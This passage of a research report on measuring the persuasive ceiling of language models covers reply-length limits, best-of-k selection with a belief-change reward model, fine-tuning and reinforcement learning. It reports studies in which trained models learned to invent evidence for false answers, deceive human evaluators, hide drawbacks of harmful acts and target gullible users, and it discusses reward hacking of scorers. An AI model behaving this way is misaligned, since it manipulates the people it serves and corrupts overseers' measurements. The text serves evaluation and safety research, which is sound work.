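Part of the explanation may be that their single message was tailored. Participants had already written down what they believed and why, so the model could address their reasons immediately. In a political conversation, those reasons may come out over several turns. If conversation helps mainly by revealing them, a written statement collected beforehand could provide much of the same benefit. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

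The result for shorter replies is also imprecise. Only 137 people were in that condition, and Costello and colleagues chose their sample sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect. The experiment could easily have missed a reduction in the effect of a quarter or a third.

Combining earlier studies has not settled whether conversation design affects how persuasive a model is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) examined it as one possible reason why studies disagree, but notes that some of the groups it compared may have been too small to show meaningful differences.

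### Limiting the length and speed of replies

The best evidence on reply length comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, whose first version had a slightly different title and some different figures. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, people rated one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, exchanged 2 to 10 turns of text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader without knowing which it was, and then rated the stance again. The control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral. People could take part more than once, so the analysis allowed for lasting differences between individuals and for how many conversations each had already had.

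All the AI persuaders in these three experiments used the information prompt. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The human persuaders were much slower. In the first experiment, elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write each message, and their messages averaged 54 words.

In the second experiment, the researchers imposed similar limits on some of the AI conversations. Delaying the replies was simple. Controlling their length was harder, because models followed word targets only loosely, some running over and others falling short. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $p_t$ is the share of the sample collected by day $t$ and $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average length so far, the new target is

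$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

For example, if the aim is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is $(51 - 24)/0.6 = 45$ words. The procedure reduced the final average to 55 words. A report should give the length participants actually read, which can differ from the length the evaluator requested.

| | No limits | Human length and speed |
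|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Persuasive effect, relative to no limits (points) | — | −4.2 (95% interval −5.5 to −2.8) |

Without limits, the AI's effect was 13.9 points across the first two experiments, so the limits removed about 30% of it. People's ratings of their conversation partner fit the information explanation. Their ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by just over half as much.

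The test is limited because length and speed changed together. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply might make people lose interest or give them time to think of objections, and either could have contributed to the 4.2 points. Running one version with short, instant replies and another with long, delayed ones would separate the two effects. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but they can't say why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the person. People might also take many arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them.

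The size of the loss suggests that additional claims have diminishing returns. The limits removed about 25 claims. At 0.30 points each, the rate from the earlier study, the AI should have lost 7.5 points instead of 4.2. Suppose that claims account for the whole loss and that each doubling of their number adds the same amount. Then a doubling is worth

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

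On that curve, one more claim adds about 0.31 points to a conversation with 12 claims and only 0.10 points to one with 37. This is a rough calculation from two conditions, but it is a reason not to estimate a ceiling by assuming that every further claim a model makes would add 0.30 points.

Reply length may also partly explain why the information prompt did not help in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In their first experiment, the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with an average of roughly 1,900 for the unlimited AI here. A short conversation leaves less room for the extra evidence the prompt asks for.

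Evaluators often have good reasons to keep replies short. Participants' time costs money, and a comparison with human writers can look unfair if one side writes five times as much. But a word limit that lowers the measured ceiling by 4.2 points has almost twice the effect of using the plain prompt instead of the best one, which lowered it by 2.3 points in the earlier study. An evaluator could therefore search for a good prompt and then lose more to a word limit than the search had gained. Either a weak prompt or a word limit could make a capable model look mediocre, but the two losses probably overlap because both reduce the number of claims, so adding them to get 6.5 points would overstate the combined loss.

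A test should limit the length of the model's messages if the actor would face the same limit. A covert account pretending to be a person has to write at roughly human speed, or people will notice. For that actor, the 9.7-point effect measured with the limits is a better guide than the 13.9-point effect measured without them. A campaign that openly offers voters a chatbot doesn't have this constraint, so an evaluator assessing that threat should let the model write without a length limit.

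## Choosing replies with a model that predicts belief change

A language model given the same prompt and conversation will usually write a different reply each time. One reply might open with a statistic and another with an example, and some will persuade better than others. **Best-of-k selection** uses a reward model to choose among k candidate replies. The method does not change the persuading model, so Hackenburg and colleagues could use it on commercial models that they could not retrain.

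### Building the scorer

The method has four steps.

1. Collect conversations with people who state their attitude before and after. The 56,283 that Hackenburg and colleagues used came from their first experiment, and most were with GPT-4o.
2. Cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on), and label each part with how far the person's view had moved by the end.
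3. Train a reward model to predict that movement from the partial conversation. The researchers also had their fine-tuned GPT-4o predict other things, such as the person's next message, to discourage it from memorising quirks of the training data.
4. In new conversations, generate k replies each time the person writes, score them all and send the winner. The researchers set k to 12 in their second experiment and 20 in their third.

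Each conversation in the training data contains only one reply at each point, so the reward model is never trained on two different replies to the same message from the same person. Much of the variation in attitude change presumably comes from the person and the issue. A reward model could predict that part well, and so look accurate on new conversations, but still be poor at ranking twelve replies to one person, which is what selecting a reply requires.

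### What selection added

On the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, selection added 2.32 points on average (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). On models their developers had already trained extensively, it made no significant difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points, −1.05 to 0.88) and added 0.80 points in the third (0.33 to 1.26). The average of those two results, weighted by precision, is 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05).

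| Model | k | Effect without selection (points) | Effect with selection (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
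| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The overall figure for the open models also includes versions with supervised fine-tuning, which did not significantly change what selection added.

Selection worked on commercial models in the third experiment and not the second, but the gap between the two results is small enough to be chance. Only about 4,000 people talked to those models in the second experiment, compared with nearly 18,000 in the third.

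Hackenburg and colleagues count these results as further evidence that information density increases persuasion, because selection also increased the number of fact-checkable claims. But the added claims would explain only a small part of the gain. On the open models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the rate they estimated across prompts, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Participants reported learning more, by 3.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so the reward model may have been choosing replies with more useful facts rather than just more facts. The replies it chose were also slightly less accurate.

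### The arithmetic of picking the best of k

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far selection could go. Let $s$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true effects, and $r$ the correlation between their scores and those effects. If both are roughly normally distributed, a candidate that scores $x$ standard deviations above average will on average be $r \times s \times x$ points more persuasive than average. The highest of $k$ scores is on average $m_k$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. So

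$$\text{expected gain} \approx r \times s \times m_k.$$

The value of $m_k$ is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. If the 2.32 points on the open models had come from a single choice among 12, then $r \times s$ would be $2.32/1.63 = 1.42$, and choosing among 100 would give about 3.6 points, which is about 1.25 points more for about eight times as many drafts.

Improving the scorer could help more than adding candidates. If $r$ is 0.5 (an invented figure), a perfect scorer would double the gain to 4.6 points with the same 12 candidates. Matching that with the existing scorer would take about 1,000 candidates.

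Improving the scorer takes data, though, and the returns diminish. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model was then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best true score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. These judgements were simulated, and real attitude change is likely to be much noisier.

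Aouad and colleagues also compare selection to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy feedback, which is essentially what the formula assumes. But they found that true scores were not exactly normal, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones for all four questions they examined. If the persuasiveness of replies follows the same pattern, much of the benefit of selection comes from avoiding bad replies. Twelve candidates would provide most of that benefit, and going to 100 would add less than 1.25 points.

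The formula also treats a whole conversation as one choice, although the average conversation had seven turns. The forecast of 3.6 points still holds if the choice at each turn adds a gain proportional to $m_k$, because the total gain is then proportional to $m_k$ too. The forecast fails if the choices interact, for example if sending the best argument on the second turn leaves only weaker ones for the fifth.

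The candidates are also not independent, since several of the twelve may make the same argument in different words. A hundred drafts from one model on one prompt could therefore contain far fewer than a hundred distinct arguments, which is another reason to treat 3.6 as optimistic.

### Why the commercial models gained less

In the third experiment, $r \times s$ for the commercial models was about $0.80/1.87 = 0.43$, less than a third of the figure for the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that $s$ was smaller because developers' training may make a model's replies more consistent, leaving less variation for the reward model to select from. They cite the spread of the reward model's scores for each model's candidate replies as support.

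That check is sensible, but it can't settle the question, because scores bunch together both when the replies are equally persuasive and when the scorer can't tell them apart. The second explanation is quite plausible here. A reward model built from GPT-4o might easily spot a muddled reply from a small Llama model but miss what makes one good GPT-4.5 reply better than another. In that case the problem is $r$, and a stronger scorer would find gains that this one missed.

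The table gives little support to a third explanation, that strong models had already persuaded people about as much as they could be persuaded. In the third experiment, the two most persuasive models gained the most from selection and the least persuasive one gained the least, although the estimates of these differences are imprecise.

To separate $r$ from $s$, an evaluator would need to know the true effects of individual replies, which means showing the same reply to many people. This is easiest with single messages. The evaluator could show twenty drafts from each model to several hundred people each, estimate how much the drafts' effects differ beyond chance, and compare those effects with the scores. This would be expensive because people's final attitudes vary by about 15 points around what their initial attitudes predict, judging by the precision of Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates.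 Showing each draft to 500 different people would take 10,000 people per model and still leave each draft's effect uncertain by about 1.4 points either way.

If the replies really are equally persuasive, choosing among them can add little more on these models unless something makes the drafts more varied. If the scorer is too weak, the 0.80-point gain reflects the limits of the GPT-4o reward model more than how persuasive GPT-4.5 could become. The newest model in these experiments dates from March 2025, so the gain on current models is also unknown.

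### Choosing across prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues call their result a lower bound because the reward model never chose between replies to different prompts, which would have varied more. The argument is sound, but the extra variety may not be worth much. The average effects of the eight prompts have a standard deviation of about 1.16 points. Suppose, generously, that the reward model could rank the prompts perfectly. Combining that spread with the 1.42 from selection within a prompt gives

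$$\sqrt{1.42^2 + 1.16^2} \times 1.63 \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

instead of 2.3. An actor could do better by using the information prompt for every candidate. That prompt was already about 2 points more persuasive than the average of the eight, and selecting among its replies would bring the total to about 4.3 points if the two gains simply add up. They may not. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from changing strategy during a conversation, such as listening first and then presenting evidence, which selection across prompts would allow.

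### When a higher score stops meaning more persuasion

In the formula, the scorer's mistakes are random noise, so a larger $k$ always helps. Real scorers also make systematic mistakes. A reward model trained on these conversations might learn that people who have changed their minds tend to receive replies thanking them for being open-minded. It could then give high scores to replies that thank people who haven't changed their minds. Such a reply may not appear among a few drafts, but it probably will among hundreds. The system will then send it because the scorer overrates it, a problem known as **over-optimisation** or reward hacking.

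*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the role of $k$ explicit. Selection can only return something the original model would have written anyway, so its chance of finding a reply that fools the scorer depends on how often the model writes one and how many drafts it makes. Suppose that one reply in a hundred gets a top score but is in fact only averagely persuasive. The chance that a set of $k$ candidates contains none of these is $0.99^k$, and selection helps only in those cases. Taking $r \times s$ as 1.42 again:

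| Candidates (k) | Gain if errors are only noise (points) | Gain if 1 reply in 100 fools the scorer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.0 |

The flaw is invented, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in practice. They treated one fixed reward model's scores as the true scores and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitating model, the true score rose at first and then stalled or fell. The curves changed smoothly with the size of the imitating model, so the researchers could predict where the true score would peak.

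Later work focuses on selection itself. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the performance of ordinary best-of-k selection rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, but that it keeps improving when answers unfamiliar to the scorer are penalised. A milder approach is to pick at random while favouring higher-scoring candidates, so that a single overrated candidate is not always chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models with 75 candidates and found that it helped only modestly, and that no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

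These results come from tasks other than persuasion, so an evaluator can't use them to locate the peak for a persuasion score. Hackenburg and colleagues used only one value of k in each experiment, so their results don't show how the gain changes with k. Selection still helped some models with 12 and 20 candidates, but 100 candidates could be past the peak.

Even if a model predicts belief change accurately, choosing replies by that prediction alone could make people less likely to do what the persuader wants. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a small model with rewards both for shifting the other party's beliefs and for getting them to accept a request. When the researchers doubled the weight on belief change, the best version of the model shifted beliefs just as far, but full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%. The exact numbers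 are uncertain because there were only 120 test cases and one training run for each weight.

### Selecting arguments in AI debates

Researchers were selecting AI arguments for persuasiveness before anyone used the method on political attitudes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge who hasn't read a story can answer a question about it correctly by listening to AI models that have. Either two models debated, each arguing for a different answer, or a single model argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, in a format called "consultancy". For their main tests, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used GPT-4-Turbo to choose the one most likely to convince a judge.

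Selection made the models more persuasive, and it worked better than having them revise their arguments after criticism from another model. When two models debated, greater persuasiveness led to more accurate judgements, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But when a single consultant argued without an opponent, AI judges became less accurate as selection increased, because it gave more help to consultants arguing for the wrong answer.

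A chatbot that argues for one side of a political issue is closer to the lone consultant. No opponent exposes its bad arguments, so selecting replies can reward an argument that merely sounds convincing. The comparison is only partial, however, because political stances usually have no answer key, and participants can look things up or draw on what they already know.

Khan and colleagues took two precautions that also apply to persuasion tests. First, they tried the selected arguments on AI judges whose preferences were not used in the selection. They found the same pattern, which suggests that they had not merely exploited quirks of GPT-4-Turbo. Second, they set strict word limits, because AI judges tend to favour longer arguments. A persuasion scorer could have the same bias. But longer replies also seem to persuade people better, so if selection produces longer messages, an evaluator has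 to work out how much of the extra length helps.

### Detecting over-optimisation

The most direct test for over-optimisation is to assign people at random to different values of k, such as 1, 12 and 100, and compare the persuasive effects. If the average score keeps rising while the effect levels off or falls, the system is over-optimising. Slower growth in the effect is not enough to show this, because $m_k$ grows slowly too.

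This test is feasible on the open models. An evaluator would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the forecast difference of 1.25 points between 12 and 100 candidates. On the commercial models, where $r \times s$ was only 0.43, the forecast difference is about 0.4 points and each group would need roughly 26,000 people. Few evaluators could afford that, so they also need cheaper checks.

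One way to check the scorer is to compare the gain it predicts from selection with the measured gain. The system already scores every candidate, so the evaluator can record how far each chosen reply's predicted belief change exceeds the average for its set of candidates, and add up these differences over the conversation. Suppose the predicted gain is 5 points, but participants' beliefs move only 2.3 points more than they do without selection. More than half of the predicted gain would be error. This check needs no participants beyond those already in the experiment.

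The evaluator can also train a second reward model on different conversations, preferably starting from a different language model, and use it to score the replies the first model picks. If the first model's scores rise with k while the second model's don't, the rise probably reflects errors in the first model. Agreement between the two is less informative, because models trained on the same kind of data can make the same errors, such as overrating replies that thank people for being open-minded.

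Reading the winning replies alongside the rejected ones may reveal such blind spots. The evaluator can look for features that become more common as k rises, such as flattery, invented statistics or assuming the person already agrees. The evaluator can then test whether a feature persuades people by randomly assigning which replies include it.

If over-optimisation makes 100 candidates work worse than 12, a test with 100 will give a figure that is too low but still a valid lower bound, provided the evaluator confirms it on new participants. A forecast from the reward model's scores, or from the formula, could be too high. The forecast of 3.6 points for 100 candidates is a reason to run the experiment, but an evaluator should not report it as part of the elicited ceiling until people have talked with the system.

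## Training a model to persuade

Best-of-k selection can only choose among replies that the model already writes. If a model writes an unusually persuasive kind of reply once in a thousand attempts, a set of 12 drafts will contain one only about 1.2% of the time. Training changes the model, so it could make that rare kind of reply the usual one. Training also requires more access to the model than selection does, so Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned only the two Llama models for persuasion.

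### What a model can learn from each kind of training

Supervised fine-tuning on examples from human writers or a stronger model can teach a small model arguments it would rarely have produced on its own. But the small model learns to copy everything in the examples, including features that didn't help persuade anyone, and the examples contain no failed attempts at persuasion.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs for the same task, one of which did better than the other. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before this stage, $\pi$ the model during it, $y_w$ the winning output and $y_l$ the losing one. Training increases

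$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)},$$

which measures how much more the model has come to favour the winner over the loser. Anything the two outputs share tends to cancel out. If both arguments open politely, the model learns little about politeness and more about whatever made one of them work.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, receives a reward for each reply or conversation, and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. It can therefore find strategies that appear in nobody's examples, including plans that only pay off several turns later. The usual objective is

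$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward, KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Selecting the best of $k$ drafts moves the output by at most $\ln k - (k-1)/k$ on the same measure, or about 1.6 for 12 drafts. Training has no such limit, so it can go further towards persuasive replies, and also further towards replies that merely fool the reward model.

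### Two studies of imitation

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points to their persuasive effect, which was not significant (p = 0.23). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, which nearly rules out a gain of one point or more. The training did raise the share of the models' claims that were accurate, by 4.9 percentage points.

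One likely reason for the small gain is that a conversation that changed someone's mind was often just a conversation with a persuadable person. Let $s$ be the spread of conversations' true persuasiveness and $\sigma$ the spread due to the people, about 15 points in this study. A conversation that moved someone $x$ points more than average was on average only

$$x \times \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

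points more persuasive than average. If $s$ is 3 (an invented figure), a conversation that beat the average by 20 points was really about 0.8 points better. Suppose the researchers had simply taken the top sixth of their conversations, and the models had imitated them perfectly. The gain would be 0.9 points, or 0.2 if $s$ is 1.5. The reward model had the same noisy data, but it learned from failures as well and could look for patterns across all 56,283 conversations, which may be why it helped more.

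Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues got a much better result from SFT in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). They trained a modified Llama-3.1-8B in stages, first on text from conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments from a dataset Anthropic published in 2024, and finally on pairs of arguments from the same dataset. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of the three resulting versions, texts from GPT-4, or single neutral sentences. Each person read texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one. All four models used the reader's personal details in their texts.

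| Source of the texts | People | Average change | Difference from neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 156 | 0.056 | — |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| The same, plus persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| The same, plus preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Persuasive SFT improved on the previous stage by 0.30 standard deviations (d). The units exaggerate the contrast with Hackenburg's 0.26 points, because Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's change over ten issues, which reduces the spread between people and so makes d larger. If a person's ten changes were unrelated, the equivalent for a single issue would be $0.30/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.09. If the standard deviation for a single issue were 15 points, the gain would be between 1.4 points (unrelated changes) and 4.5 points (identical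 changes). The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for d of about 0.1 to 0.5. The difference between the studies is probably real, but it may not be large.

The baselines could account for much of the difference between the two studies' results. Hackenburg's Llama models had already learned to hold ordinary conversations and were instructed to persuade, so SFT had to improve on models that were already persuasive. Dalmiere's baseline had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website, and some of the gain may come from undoing that training. The study did not test persuasive SFT on a model that had skipped the conspiracy stage. Dalmiere's models may also have received different instructions. When the researchers checked the models for coherent output, they told the conspiracy-trained version to be informative and the later versions to be persuasive. If they generated the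 participants' texts in the same way, part of the gain comes from the prompt.

The formats and data also differ. Dalmiere's models trained on short written arguments and then wrote the same kind of text, while Hackenburg's trained on transcripts and then had to converse with someone who might raise any objection, which seems harder to learn by imitation. The Anthropic arguments were written to persuade, whereas Hackenburg's examples were chosen for an outcome that depended heavily on the listener. Dalmiere and colleagues also picked the issues on which people had changed their minds most in an earlier study, which leaves more room for a better text to have a larger effect.

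Dalmiere's study has weaknesses that make it hard to rely on. The researchers did not preregister it, which they say was an oversight. They say they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, but readers cannot verify this. The main result (p = 0.006) would still be significant after a correction for testing three hypotheses. The data also violated several assumptions of the planned test, including that people's starting attitudes would matter equally in every group. This probably has little effect on the main result, because it compares two averages from groups of similar size and spread.

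The GPT-4 result is more worrying because GPT-4, with instructions to persuade and personal details about each reader, did no better than a single sentence restating the claim. In Hackenburg's study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by several points. Either something went wrong with the GPT-4 texts or the measure missed real persuasion, and in both cases the study loses its only comparison with a model of known ability. A supplementary regression also conflicts with the table. It puts GPT-4 0.127 ahead of the neutral sentences among people with a typical starting attitude, and the preference-trained model 0.121 behind the SFT model, although the plain averages are nearly equal in both comparisons. Random assignment should make these figures roughly agree, so some are probably wrong or mislabelled.

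The two studies are compatible if SFT helps a model that is weak at writing single messages but adds little to one that can already argue in conversation. An evaluator with a capable model should therefore expect little gain from training it to imitate successful transcripts, at least when each transcript has been tried on only one person.

### Weak evidence on preference optimisation

Preference optimisation added almost nothing in Dalmiere's study (d = 0.03), but the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.24, so the true gain could be nearly as large as the estimate for SFT. The test was also hard for the method, because the pairs reused arguments that the model had already imitated. Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim whose effects on readers' ratings differed by more than two points. If different people read the two arguments, many of those gaps will reflect differences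 between the readers rather than the arguments. They also chose their training settings by how coherent the output was, and never tuned the method for persuasion.

Advertising provides better data for training reward models, since thousands of people can see the same text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) compared two reward models trained on past adverts that differed only in wording. One was trained on which advert in each pair got more clicks, and the other was trained to predict each advert's click rate directly. The model trained on pairs was better at ranking similar texts. Paired data might also help a reward model like Hackenburg's, which had to choose among replies in a conversation, but collecting it would be expensive because the evaluator would have to try both replies on many people.

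### Reinforcement learning against simulated listeners

Most published work on reinforcement learning for persuasion uses language models as listeners instead of people, because models cost little and can be queried indefinitely. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to argue for claims drawn from earlier studies and debate websites. A second Llama model played the listener and chose one of seven positions, from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. The persuader's reward was how far the listener moved towards the claim. Cheng and You then tested the trained model on two other listeners. The table gives the average movement over three rounds of argument for one of the two training algorithms they tried. The other gave similar results.

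| Simulated listener | Before training | After training | Gain (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The model learned something that carried over to listeners not used in its training. But swapping one listener for another changed the untrained model's result by up to 1.13 points, more than three times the largest gain from training. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about the size of the effect on people from a score against one simulated listener. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, did better without any persuasion training, moving the Llama listener by 1.27 points. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the listener had reacted reasonably, but did not test whether the trained model could persuade them.

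*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* gives the clearest example of a model learning a plan through reinforcement learning. After each turn, the researchers asked the simulated listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was more open to the proposal, and recorded the probability of each answer. When training rewarded improvement in those answers as well as a final yes, the small persuader model won full acceptance in 52.5% of test cases, compared with 35.8% when training rewarded only the result and the quality of the whole conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt and no extra training, won full acceptance in 25.8%.

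Without being instructed to, the trained model opened about 80% of conversations with questions about the listener's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. Selection could produce this sequence only if the original model already wrote suitable replies at each step. The researchers' rules for the listeners also favoured this approach, because a listener accepted only after the persuader had dealt with its concerns and became more resistant if the persuader repeated itself. Acceptance ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which model played the listener, and the study leaves open whether people would reward the same strategy.

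### Reinforcement learning on human responses

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work that uses large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model on measured changes in people's beliefs. Even the largest recent comparison with human experts, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, relied on the information prompt for its AI persuaders. Someone who used such reinforcement learning might achieve larger effects than any reported so far, but there is no good basis for estimating how much larger.

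Unlike a simulated listener, a person can't hear several different arguments from exactly the same starting point. A researcher would have to try the arguments on different people, whose reactions vary by about 15 points for reasons unrelated to the argument. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of conversations, since Hackenburg and colleagues collected tens of thousands. A researcher could instead train against a reward model, which averages over many people but brings back the danger of over-optimisation. Hackenburg and colleagues could have used their reward model this way, but they used it only to choose replies.

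Jiang and colleagues used this approach at a very large scale, with clicks instead of beliefs as the measure. They used their reward model to train AdLlama, which suggests new wordings to people placing adverts on Facebook. In a ten-week trial, they randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to either AdLlama or a version trained only to imitate good adverts. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view (p = 0.03), a relative increase that might raise an advert's click rate from 3.0% to 3.2%. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, so the trial measured the tool's effect on their campaigns, not the effect of the text alone. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related system that learns from live clicks and aims to beat the human-written advert for the same product.

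These advertising results show that a company can improve a model by training it on the behaviour of huge numbers of people. They can't be converted into points of persuasive effect, because people can click out of curiosity or annoyance, and many adverts don't try to change a belief.

The nearest case for beliefs is a much smaller study in which persuasion was unintended. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long passages and justify its answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that a reward model expects people to approve. In one version of the experiment, the reward model had learned from human judgements that Khan and colleagues collected for their debate experiments. Wen and colleagues then gave 35 paid evaluators three minutes per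 question, access to the passage, and a bonus for judging correctly.

The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made wrong answers much more convincing. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of them before the training and 65.1% after. Training with a second reward model, based on people's general preferences between chatbots, raised the rate by almost as much, from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models learned to select favourable evidence, or invent it, and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The models were small, and judging an answer in three minutes is very different from reconsidering a political opinion, but the results are direct evidence that reinforcement learning on predicted human approval can change what people believe.

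### What ordinary developer training does

AI companies use human approval to train their own models on a far larger scale. The two releases of GPT-4o are thought to differ only in post-training, so the 3.50-point gap between them gives some idea of how much developers' training can affect persuasiveness.

To estimate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to their models' persuasiveness against the logarithm of the compute used in training. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasiveness (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), so a hundredfold increase over today's models would add a predicted 3.19 points. On that line, matching the gap between the two releases would take about 160 times as much compute, with a range of about 40 to 1,900 times from the uncertainty in the slope alone.

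Larger models were more persuasive when training was the same. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models identical training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, and each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among models whose developers had each trained them differently, the estimate was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3 probably used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 five or six times as much, yet both were less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o.

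The 3.50-point difference comes from a single pair of releases, and OpenAI has not explained what it changed, so it is not a reliable estimate of the typical effect of developer training. The next update could make a model less persuasive. The prediction for a hundredfold increase also assumes that the line continues well beyond the models tested. But the comparison does show that a model can become much more persuasive without getting bigger. An evaluator who retests only when a developer announces a larger model could miss such a jump. The newer release's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower.

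### Persuasion as a by-product

OpenAI may not have intended to make GPT-4o more persuasive, and several experiments show how a developer could do so by accident. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one scenario, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, and those who went ahead tended to have a good time and rate the model more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

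In another scenario, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging them to do something harmful. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else normal advice. A test on typical users would miss this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it too. However, the researchers made the vulnerable users easy to spot by including background details that implied they were gullible. They also accept that the scenario with undecided users was unrealistic. A real chatbot would have to infer vulnerability from subtler clues, unless it had stored a long history of the user's messages.

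Training models to compete for an audience can make them more persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. In sales, the simulated audience chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the untrained version's in 55.9% of comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained version's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is a rare case in which a gain measured on simulated listeners carried over to people at almost the same size, although choosing between two product descriptions takes much less persuasion than changing a belief.

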